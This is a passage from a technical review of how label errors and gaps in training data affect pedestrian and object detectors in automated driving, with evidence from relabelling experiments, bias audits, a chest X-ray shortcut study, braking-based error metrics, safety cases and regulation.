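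The annotators' certainty also came partly from the design of the task, which showed them a suggested class that they could accept. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class received an average of 90% of the votes, compared with 73% when another group saw no suggestion. A statistical correction lowered the 90% to 81%, which is still above 73%, so the published soft labels for these objects are probably still too confident. Training on soft labels instead of single classes made RT-DETR-L's confidence slightly more accurate, but gave mixed results for YOLOv8-L.

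### What happens when detectors train on corrected labels

As with fault injection, a fair comparison changes only the training labels and keeps the images, architecture and test labels the same. If the test labels change too, a higher score could come from a better detector or an easier test. In 2022, Ma, Ushiku and Sagara re-annotated parts of COCO and Open Images for a preliminary study of how corrected labels affect detectors.

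*Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports the clearest positive result. The team used the KAIST dataset, which pairs each colour image from a car with a thermal image. They relabelled all 7,601 training images and tested every detector on the same labels, which another team had already improved. The detector's miss rate fell from 11.63% with the original training labels to 7.45% with the corrected ones. Li and colleagues averaged results over five training runs, so such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

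The corrections helped most at night, when the miss rate fell by 56%, compared with 24% by day. From the published starting values, this works out to a drop from 13.7% to about 6% at night and from 10.6% to about 8% by day. To find out which errors mattered, Li and colleagues also trained detectors on labels with one type of error left uncorrected:

- badly fitting boxes, often a large box around a small person
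- wrong classes and missing annotations
- people whose positions in the colour and thermal images did not match, usually because the car was turning

The three types contributed about equally by day. At night, most of the improvement came from better-fitting boxes.

The detector's design may have made badly fitting boxes unusually harmful. The detector was trained to mark which pixels belong to a person as well as to predict boxes. KAIST has no outlines of people, so every pixel inside a labelled box was treated as part of a person, and a box that was too large mislabelled many pixels. The corrected training labels may also follow the same conventions as the improved test labels, which would account for some of the gain. Even so, the experiment shows that real errors in a published dataset can cause more than a third of a detector's misses.

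*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* separates real improvement from agreement with the test labels. It relabelled the Caltech pedestrian dataset, whose boxes had a systematic error. The original annotators drew boxes in only some of the video frames, and software filled in the frames between by moving each box in a straight line. People bob up and down as they walk, so most of the software's boxes were slightly too high or too low.

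The researchers trained a detector on each of three versions of the labels and scored it on held-out images against both the original and the new labels. The "partly corrected" version added boxes for missing people and removed false boxes, but left the other boxes where they were.

| Training labels | Miss rate, original test labels | Miss rate, new test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.6% | 33.0% |
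| Partly corrected | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| New | 31.7% | 25.7% |

Partly correcting the training labels lowered the miss rate on both tests. The detector must have become better at finding people, because it improved even on test labels that still contained the kinds of errors removed from its training data. Moving the boxes as well made hardly any difference on the new test labels and made the score much worse on the original ones. A reader who saw only the last row could conclude that the new training labels were better or worse than the originals, depending on the test.

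Better-placed boxes did help in a larger experiment. The researchers used a detector trained on half of the new labels to adjust the boxes in a training set ten times the size. Training on the adjusted boxes lowered the miss rate from 19.2% to 17.0% against the original test labels and from 17.2% to 14.5% against the new ones. But these detectors date from before neural networks became the standard approach, and the researchers describe their training method as inherently sensitive to label errors.

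Penquitt and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more recent detectors. The table shows how many points of mAP each detector gained or lost when trained on the new labels instead of the original ones. The first number in each cell is the change on the original test labels, and the second is the change on the new test labels.

| Detector | Cityscapes | PASCAL VOC | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +0.7 / +1.5 | −2.7 / +0.3 | −36.3 / +28.6 |
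| RT-DETR-L | −0.1 / +1.1 | +0.1 / +1.8 | −44.0 / +34.1 |
| YOLOv8-L | −0.5 / +0.4 | −2.2 / +0.9 | −43.4 / +27.5 |

All nine comparisons show a gain on the new test labels, but only Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes and RT-DETR-L on PASCAL VOC show a gain on both sets. Those two gains are small, and each figure apparently comes from a single training run, so they could be due to chance. Real label errors in Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC therefore seem to have done little damage to average performance. This supports the view that models tolerate most data defects, but all the detectors had already trained on COCO, so they could recognise people and cars before they saw either set of labels. The mAP figures could also hide a larger change in one class. For instance, the new Cityscapes training labels contain 39% more bicycles, but the table does not show whether the detectors became better at finding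 them.

The KITTI results show how strongly the conventions of the training labels affect what a detector learns. Whichever set of labels was used for testing, the version of a detector trained on that set outscored the other by 27.5 to 44 points. These scores cannot show which version would be safer in a car. Penquitt and colleagues suggest testing against a third, independent set of labels or on a different task. A team would first have to decide whether its vehicle needs to detect the objects that KITTI's annotators marked "don't care".

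## Whether gaps in the data explain failures in new conditions

Re-annotation improves the labels on existing images, but it cannot add conditions that nobody recorded, such as rainy nights or distant trucks. These gaps in coverage are the other kind of data defect said to cause perception failures. Detectors miss more people at night, in rain and at long range, but people are also harder to see in those conditions. To attribute the failures to the dataset, a study has to show that the same detector would have done better with different training data.

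### Rare examples and shortcuts

Abrecht and colleagues point out that some objects appear so rarely in traffic datasets that a detector may predict them less accurately than common ones. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) separates two effects that people often group together as "too little data". A few examples can fit many different rules, so the model may learn a wrong one. Rare examples also have little influence on training, because the usual loss counts every example equally.

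Suppose 9,900 pedestrians in the training data are on foot and 100 are in wheelchairs. An adjustment to the model that lowers the loss by 0.01 for each person on foot and raises it by 0.9 for each wheelchair user reduces the total loss by 99 − 90 = 9, so training favours it. If each wheelchair user's loss counted ten times, the same adjustment would raise the total by 801. Reweighting can therefore give wheelchair users enough influence on training, but adding more kinds of wheelchair to the data requires new recordings.

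Detectors do not always perform worse on classes with fewer training examples. In the EuroCity Persons training data, pedestrians outnumber cyclists and other riders by ten to one, yet a detector trained on both had a miss rate of 9.3% for pedestrians and 8.8% for riders. The absolute number of examples may matter more than the share. In experiments on the same dataset, performance improved with the logarithm of the number of training images, so each doubling brought about the same gain. If this holds within a single condition, adding 500 examples to an existing 500 helps as much as adding 50,000 to an existing 50,000.

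A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, like the crossing stripes in the earlier toy model. A dataset with plenty of examples and no wrong labels can still encourage shortcuts if it lacks certain combinations, such as people away from crossings.

### Night, rain and children

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the driving comparisons here. The researchers ran eight published detectors on 8,311 street images. They labelled 20,115 of the people in these images as adults or children, and only 591 were children. The table shows the share of people missed, averaged over the detectors.

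| Images | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| No rain | 17.9% | 39.2% |
| Rain | 29.1% | 50.6% |

The gap between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The figures for rain are much less certain because only 277 images were rainy, and the published percentages imply that those images showed about 20 children.

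Brandao had already audited older algorithms, which relied on hand-designed features, in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) and found that they were clearly worse at detecting children than adults. The gap has therefore persisted even though detection methods have changed completely.

The averages hide a large difference between detectors at night.

 

The four general-purpose detectors missed 8.1% of adults by day and 12.7% at night, while the four specialist pedestrian detectors missed 29.5% and 62.7%. All eight were tested on the same images, so the night images still contained enough information to find most adults. However, Li and colleagues did not report false positives, and the general-purpose detectors may have found more people partly by reporting more boxes. The detectors also came already trained from public collections and differ in both design and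 training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Skin tone

Wilson and colleagues tested whether eight detectors trained on COCO performed differently by skin tone on BDD, the American driving dataset. They used 487 people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, 387 with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, average precision was 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. At 0.75, it was 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

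Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 and 3,513 other people from the same dataset. On average, their detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned and 29.7% of darker-skinned people, which is consistent with the earlier result at that threshold. A preprint of their study was titled "Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street", and later papers still cite it for that claim, but the revised version found no significant overall difference.

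Even the gap in box accuracy is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues estimate that average precision measured on 100 people can be off by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would require testing on about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight detectors showed a gap in the same direction, but they were tested on the same 487 people, so their results are not independent. The researchers also report that the gap persisted on the larger set of training images.

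### Few objects at braking distance

For distance, there is direct evidence of a gap in the data. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (2023), calculated how far ahead a car must detect a stationary obstacle in order to stop. At speed v and deceleration a, the braking distance is

s = v²/(2a)

which comes to about 93 metres at 130 km/h with a deceleration of 7 m/s². This assumes that the car brakes instantly, and a delay of one second would add 36 metres.

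They then counted the annotated objects beyond that distance in six driving datasets released between 2012 and 2020 or 2021. KITTI, Waymo and ONCE had none. Audi's A2D2 had four vehicles and no pedestrians, nuScenes had 2,464 vehicles and 6 pedestrians, and Lyft's dataset had 1,574 vehicles and 55 pedestrians. Of the roughly 790,000 annotated pedestrians in the six datasets, 61 are far enough away to matter for braking on a motorway.

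Whether this shortage is a defect depends on the operational design domain. Four of the datasets cover only city driving, where the braking distance at 50 km/h is 14 metres. The shortage may also be partly a labelling problem. Diviš and colleagues suggest that the cameras had too little resolution or that annotators skipped objects below a certain size. Waymo's lidar data also stop at 75 metres. Visible cars without boxes would be missing annotations rather than gaps in coverage. The audit did not involve training any detectors, so it does not show how much the shortage affects performance.

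Audits of child detection have a similar limitation. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera dataset, calculates that automatic emergency braking must detect a one-metre-tall child when the child is 16.5 or 23.3 pixels tall in the image, depending on the sensor. Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall. Pixel heights from different cameras are not directly comparable, but the 20-point gap probably leaves out many of the children a car would need to detect earliest.

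### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Chest X-rays provide a well-documented example of a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks of the same kind on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on other patients. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

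| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. With rates this different, a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does well on the combined set, regardless of what the lungs show. The published rates imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in that set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. The rule therefore ranks a random pneumonia image above a random other image with probability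 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count half and add about 0.12, for a total of 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. One network trained to do so correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have removed the shortcut.

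To test whether the hospitals' unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
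| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the rates became more unequal, the network scored higher at the training hospitals, and those scores overstated its performance in Indiana by a wider margin. The groups had the same size and the same number of cases, so this is strong evidence that the composition of the data inflated the scores.

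The evidence that it also made the network worse in Indiana is weaker. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the scores of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The network trained on all available images from both hospitals had the highest Indiana score, even though the hospitals' rates were very unequal, perhaps because it learned from far more images.

A model can learn shortcuts even when all its data come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

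But a drop in performance at a new hospital can also come from an error in image processing, like the missing contrast adjustment in the eye-disease study, so it does not prove that the model relied on a shortcut.

### Separating the data from the difficulty

Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, which could produce the whole gap in detection. Suppose a detector misses 50% of figures that are small in the image and 10% of large ones, whatever their age. If 70% of the children in the test images are small but only 20% of the adults are, it misses 38% of children and 18% of adults. The gap is 20 points, about what Li and colleagues measured, although the detector is equally likely to miss a child and an adult of the same size in the image. Adding images of nearby children, who appear large, to the training data would not help.

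The simplest way to check whether another factor explains a performance gap is matching, which means comparing only cases that are similar in that factor. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how well detectors find people in different poses, then repeated the comparison using only people more than 110 pixels tall. The gaps stayed in the same direction and changed by less than 1.5 points on average, so size does not explain them. When Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people from their comparison, the gap by skin tone at the stricter threshold grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points.

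Li and colleagues did not match children and adults by size, but they did sort the images into three levels of contrast. The gap stayed between 18 and 21 points at every level, so the overall contrast of the image is not the main cause. They also removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, which hardly changed the gap. This check, which they present as a test of data imbalance, changed only the test data after the detectors had been trained, so it cannot show whether more children in the training data would have helped.

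A simulator can change one property of a scene and keep the rest the same. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to fill a town with copies of one pedestrian at a time, in one kind of weather at a time. They tested the transformer-based detector of Carion and colleagues on about 1,000 images for each combination of pedestrian and weather. Without fog, recall differed by up to 9.5 points between pedestrians of different body sizes. Pedestrians close to the car showed no such difference, which suggests that the detector has trouble with figures that appear small in the image rather than with children in particular.

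Skin tone made little difference in the simulator. In real photographs, the same detector had generally done better on lighter-skinned people. But most measures reversed when Pathiraja and colleagues kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, so something else in the scenes was evidently affecting the comparison. The simulator was also limited, because it had only one suitable pedestrian per skin tone, and clothes covered everything but the face and hands.

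Even if size explains why a model detects children less reliably than adults, the gap can still cause harm, because a car needs the same distance to stop for either. The training data could still be a cause, since it may contain too few small figures.

### Changing only the training data

The most direct test is to train the same detector on different selections of training data. EuroCity Persons did this for three difficult conditions. For night, it replaced daytime training images with the same number of night-time ones. For small and partly hidden people, it kept the images the same and either included those people as training examples or ignored them during training. The table shows the miss rates.

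| Difficult condition | Miss rate in the easier condition | Difficult cases left out of training | Difficult cases included | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 14.5% | 33.4% | 18.6% | 78% |
| 30 to 60 pixels tall | 7.4% | 23.4% | 16.6% | 43% |
| 40% to 80% hidden | 7.4% | 50.8% | 34.2% | 38% |

Most of the gap at night was therefore due to the training data, while most of the gap for hidden people remained. The share for small people is probably an underestimate, because the training set that left them out still included people 40 to 60 pixels tall. The remaining gaps may exist because the images lack information or because the model needs still more examples. A mixed training set the same size as the others gave a miss rate of 23.1% at night and 14.6% by day, so adding night images barely raised the daytime miss rate.

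Geography mattered less. The team trained detectors on 15,000 pedestrians from either western or eastern central Europe and repeated this with 20 different splits of the data. Detectors trained on the other region had miss rates 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than those trained on the region being tested, a difference that was small but too consistent to be chance.

The team also changed the detector's input while keeping the same people in the training data. Enlarging every image by 30% before processing lowered the miss rate for small people from 23.4% to 17.1%, nearly the same improvement as adding small people to the training data. An engineer could therefore blame the original misses on either the dataset or the image resolution, since changing either one reduced them.

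Wilson and colleagues tried to close the gap between skin tones without collecting new data. Their training set had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, so they gave darker-skinned people more weight in the loss. With triple weight, average precision at the 0.75 threshold rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, so low weight in training was probably not its main cause.

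CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web, copes unusually well with unfamiliar kinds of image. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separately varied the size of the training set, its diversity, the use of captions and the loss function. They found that diverse training images were the main reason for CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contributed little.

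Later work examined what kind of diversity in the training data matters. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues retrained CLIP without the images that most resembled the test images, and it still did well overall. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by some of the same researchers, removed whole styles of image, such as drawings, and performance on those styles fell considerably. CLIP classifies whole images, so the results may not apply to detectors. If they do, a detector needs night scenes in its training data, but not scenes from the particular street where it must detect a pedestrian.

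## When a perception error becomes a hazard

Most experiments on training data report only a performance score, such as the miss rate at night. But whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision also depends on how far away the person is, how long the detector keeps missing them, and what the rest of the vehicle does meanwhile.

### Why average precision is a poor guide to danger

Suppose a car is driving at 36 km/h (10 metres per second) towards a stationary object and needs 0.3 seconds to react. To stop just in time, it must brake with a deceleration of

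a = v²/(2(d − 0.3v))

where v is its speed and d is the distance at which the detector reports the object. This is the simplest case of a formula that Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use to grade perception errors. The table applies it to a parked car 80 metres away that the detector misses for one frame (0.1 seconds), and to a pedestrian 15 metres away whom it misses for a full second.

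| Object | Distance when reported | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car, reported at once | 80 m | 0.65 m/s² |
| Parked car, missed for one frame | 79 m | 0.66 m/s² |
| Pedestrian, reported at once | 15 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| Pedestrian, missed for one second | 5 m | 25 m/s² |

Kaul and colleagues treat 10 m/s² as the physical limit of a car's brakes. Braking firmly at 7 m/s², the car needs about 10 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the reaction time. It stops 5 metres short of a pedestrian if the detector reports them at once, but hits them at about 31 km/h if the detector takes a second longer.

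Average precision does not reflect this difference. At ten frames per second, the one-second miss counts as ten missed pedestrians. Ten people standing 80 metres away, each missed in a single frame, would lower recall by the same amount. The severity-weighted metric of Chan and colleagues accounts for which classes a detector confuses, but not for distance or duration.

Kaul and colleagues propose scoring a missed object by the highest deceleration the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. They score a false positive (a phantom) by multiplying the average deceleration it calls for by the time it lasts. A phantom that calls for gentle braking at 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds therefore scores 17.5 m/s, while one that calls for 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scores 9.5 m/s.

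They applied these measures to three systems that detect and track vehicles. These are the results for cars in nuScenes:

| System | Sensors | Missed cars | Braking demand from misses (sum of peaks, m/s²) | Phantom cars | Unnecessary slowing (sum, m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | lidar | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | lidar and camera | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

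CenterPoint produces more phantoms than AB3DMOT but would cause a third less unnecessary slowing. BEVFusion has by far the fewest phantoms but misses the most cars. Part of this difference may come from the confidence cut-off, which was 0.1 for all three systems although their confidence scores are not comparable.

Across both datasets in the study, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. Most of the remaining errors are not emergencies either. The test for a possible collision ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed nuScenes cars rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. The measures also use recorded drives, in which the car does not react to the errors. One phantom object scored a speed loss of 200 m/s (720 km/h), far more than any car could lose. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases worth examining, not as proof of safety.

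### What tracking, fusion and emergency braking filter out

A tracker links detections from one frame to the next and predicts where each object is going. If the detector misses a car for two or three frames, the tracker keeps the car at its predicted position, so the gap doesn't affect the software that plans the vehicle's path. The tracker can't do this for an object the detector never found. Many trackers also wait for several detections before they accept a new object. This removes false detections that last only one frame, but it also delays the response to a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

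Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of pedestrians, for unrelated reasons. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a person, it fails to brake for only 0.25% of pedestrians. If it brakes only when both sensors detect a person, it has fewer false alarms but fails to brake for 9.75%.

These figures hold only if the misses are unrelated. If parked vans hide 2% of pedestrians from both sensors, no method of combining the two can bring the miss rate below 2%. Shared training data can also cause related misses. Teams often train a camera model and a lidar model on the same 3D boxes, so if annotators left out people on scooters, both models may learn to ignore them. A radar that reports any solid object would not share this error.

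Automatic emergency braking adds a further layer of protection. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes simulations of a last-resort brake that works alongside the main driving system. The brake failed to respond in only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions when a vehicle ahead braked, but in 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions when something crossed the car's path. The system usually waits until several consecutive scans show danger, which helped to limit false braking to 1.1% of harmless crossings. A more sensitive setting would probably respond to more dangerous crossings but also brake for more harmless ones.

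All of these layers work best against brief errors that affect one sensor, but systematic data defects tend to cause persistent errors that affect several sensors. A detector that has learned to ignore people on scooters will miss the same rider in frame after frame, and any other model trained on the same labels may miss the rider too.

### From misperception patterns to tolerable error rates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It needs to connect the detector's error rate to the probability of a crash. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal method for this.

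They start with errors in a single frame, such as "a missed object within 20 metres". A misperception pattern is a condition on a sequence of frames, for example that this error occurs in at least 30% of them. A pattern is hazardous only in certain situations, so they pair each one with a driving situation, such as approaching a stopped car. For each pair,

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

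Adding up the pairs and an allowance for unforeseen situations gives an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors.

Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that runs ten times a second. The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. From physics and simulation, they calculated that the car must then fail to brake for another five frames, in the worst case, before a crash becomes unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during the approach, which lasts up to 55 frames. If every miss is independent and the detector misses the car with probability p in each frame, then

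P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. They estimated p from frames in KITTI that show a car ahead, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval to be cautious.

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Cautious miss rate | Chance of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not crowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
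| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

The chance of at least 14 misses is about 1 in 10,000 per approach, weighted by how common each type of scene is. Salay and colleagues conservatively count every such approach as a crash and assume one stopped car every 500 metres, which gives an upper limit of one crash per 5,000 km. An actual crash rate that high would be unacceptable. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit because the estimate for them is based on only 67 frames, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. More test frames could lower the limit without any change to the detector.

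A team can also work backwards from a target crash rate to a tolerable error rate. Suppose it accepts one such crash per 5 million km, or one per 10 million approaches. By the same formula, the detector can miss the car ahead in at most about 4.5% of frames. Lowering the miss rate from 6.7% to 4.5% makes a run of 14 misses about a hundred times less likely.

This large benefit depends on the misses being independent. Salay and colleagues point out that independence is a reasonable assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where a detector that misses the car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is a kind of trailer that the detector never recognises. The average miss rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the car using the detector now hits one stopped vehicle in 1,000, or one every 500 km, unless another sensor or a driver intervenes.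 A gap in the training data can cause this kind of repeated miss.

The calculated limit also depends heavily on how the analysis treats the tracker. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the stopped-car example with a camera detector and images from BDD. They counted every miss in a single frame as a crash, even though their system had a tracker. Their limit is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, about 2,300 times the 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ that Salay and colleagues calculated. If their limit were the crash rate, the car would crash about every 2 km. The detectors and data also differ, so the treatment of the tracker does not explain the whole gap.

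### Simulated drives with missing and false detections

Closed-loop simulation shows what a vehicle does after a perception error, because the simulated car acts on what it detects and its actions change what happens next. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* reports the clearest effect on collisions.

In that 2025 study, the car ahead temporarily disappeared from the simulated vehicle's perception. On a highway, disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the distance between the cars fell below a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% with normal perception. In the example by Salay and colleagues, the tracker would have bridged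 a half-second gap in detection, so the same detection error can be harmless in one vehicle and cause a crash in another.

Position errors can also cause needless or late braking. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines vehicles that share sensor data with each other. When a false position placed a car from the next lane in front of the simulated vehicle, the vehicle braked needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost 11.7 km/h on average. When a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appeared to be outside it, the vehicle braked late in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

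*CARE* (2026) found a smaller effect from missed detections in a simulated system in which a camera helps determine where the lidar scans. Removing up to 40% of the camera's detections did not change which of the tested sensing methods worked best. However, no run ended in a collision under any method, so the experiment could not show whether the missed detections made collisions more likely.

Collisions can also happen when perception works. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the nuScenes dataset to analyse four systems that plan a path directly from sensor data. In 71% to 85% of the collision cases, the system had detected the object that its planned path would hit. VAD, one of the four, had missed the object in 21% of its collision cases, and the cases that were neither detections nor misses involved classes that the benchmark does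 not score. Better detection alone would therefore probably not have prevented most of these collisions.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) reports simulated drives on 155 routes, each repeated with three random seeds. Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions, because another vehicle hit the car from the side or behind, or the need to brake arose too late. The researchers therefore also counted missed and unnecessary braking, and they describe their experiment as a study of braking behaviour rather than driving safety.

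None of these studies begins with a training-data defect. In the two with the largest effects, the errors came from simulated attacks, which are designed to last long enough to affect driving. A direct test would be to train one detector on complete labels and another on labels that omit people on scooters, connect each to the same tracker, planner and brakes, and count collisions over the same simulated drives. Without such a test, the case for harm combines separate findings that data defects can cause missed detections and that some missed detections cause collisions.

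### What safety cases, standards and law require

Engineers who write safety requirements cannot wait for that experiment, so they set limits on errors and then work out what data a model needs to stay within them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete example. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a camera model then classifies each object as a pedestrian or not. A further check rejects images that look unlike the training data. The car brakes only if an object passes all of these steps, so the camera model can prevent braking even when the radar detection is correct.

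The team considered two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is very severe, but a driver can still brake. Braking for a phantom is somewhat less severe, but the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The resulting requirements include the following limits:

- The model may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It may report at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
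- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.

The limit on sequences is stricter than it looks. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7% of pedestrians would miss someone at least twice in 4.2% of sequences. To meet the limit, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3%. Yet a detector that never recognised people in wheelchairs could pass if they appeared in fewer than 1% of the test sequences.

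Borg and colleagues require training and test data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must cover pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, from all angles, including some who are partly hidden. Every pedestrian must have a correct label, and each bounding box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary. A table links these data requirements to the limits on the model's errors. It links label accuracy to the requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 cm and to the general requirement to recognise them, but not to the 7% limit on misses. It lists the limit on sequences as unrelated to the data requirements.

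That last entry is hard to reconcile with the drone experiment described earlier, in which runs of missing labels did much more damage than the same number of scattered ones. The gap may not matter for SMIRK, because the simulator generates its labels automatically. But a team that copied the table for hand-labelled video could overlook one of the most plausible ways a data defect could become dangerous.

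SMIRK also shows how a dataset can be complete as a whole while its training portion is not. The simulator offers eight pedestrian figures, and the team trained the detector on three, all adults. Reserving the child and the construction worker for the final verification images makes verification a demanding test of whether the detector generalises, but the detector never trained on either figure.

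The numerical limits come largely from earlier examples of safety cases, which the team adapted and then checked against SMIRK's performance. They are requirements for this system, but they are not evidence that a detector with an 8% miss rate would injure more people or that a box 12% too large would cause any harm.

International standards are less specific about numbers. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024 and has already marked it for revision. One clause covers a dataset's life cycle, from safety analysis and requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. ISO explains in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Each project needs its own safety argument, and other standards cover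 hazard analysis. A manufacturer that follows every data management step must therefore still show that the vehicle is safe.

Czarnecki and Salay suggest how such an argument could address annotation errors. They would measure how often annotators disagree, treat the result as one source of uncertainty about what the system perceives, and limit the total uncertainty according to the risk of a crash in each situation. This would include label quality in the risk calculation, but they do not specify how to measure its effect.

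Article 10 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

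Article 10 does not apply directly to ordinary cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate type-approval rules, which a car model must meet before it can be sold. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. Until it does, a carmaker whose annotators missed every person on a scooter would not breach Article 10, but the finished vehicle would still have to meet the type-approval rules.

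## Whether real accidents and recalls can be traced to training data

Accident investigators work backwards from a crash, unlike experimenters, who start with a perception error and test whether it leads to one. Investigators sometimes have recordings of the perception software's output in the final seconds before the crash. Their findings are the most direct public evidence on whether data defects have hurt anyone.

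### What an attribution to data would need

Suppose an automated car hits a person on a scooter, and someone blames missing annotations. Four things would be needed to show this:

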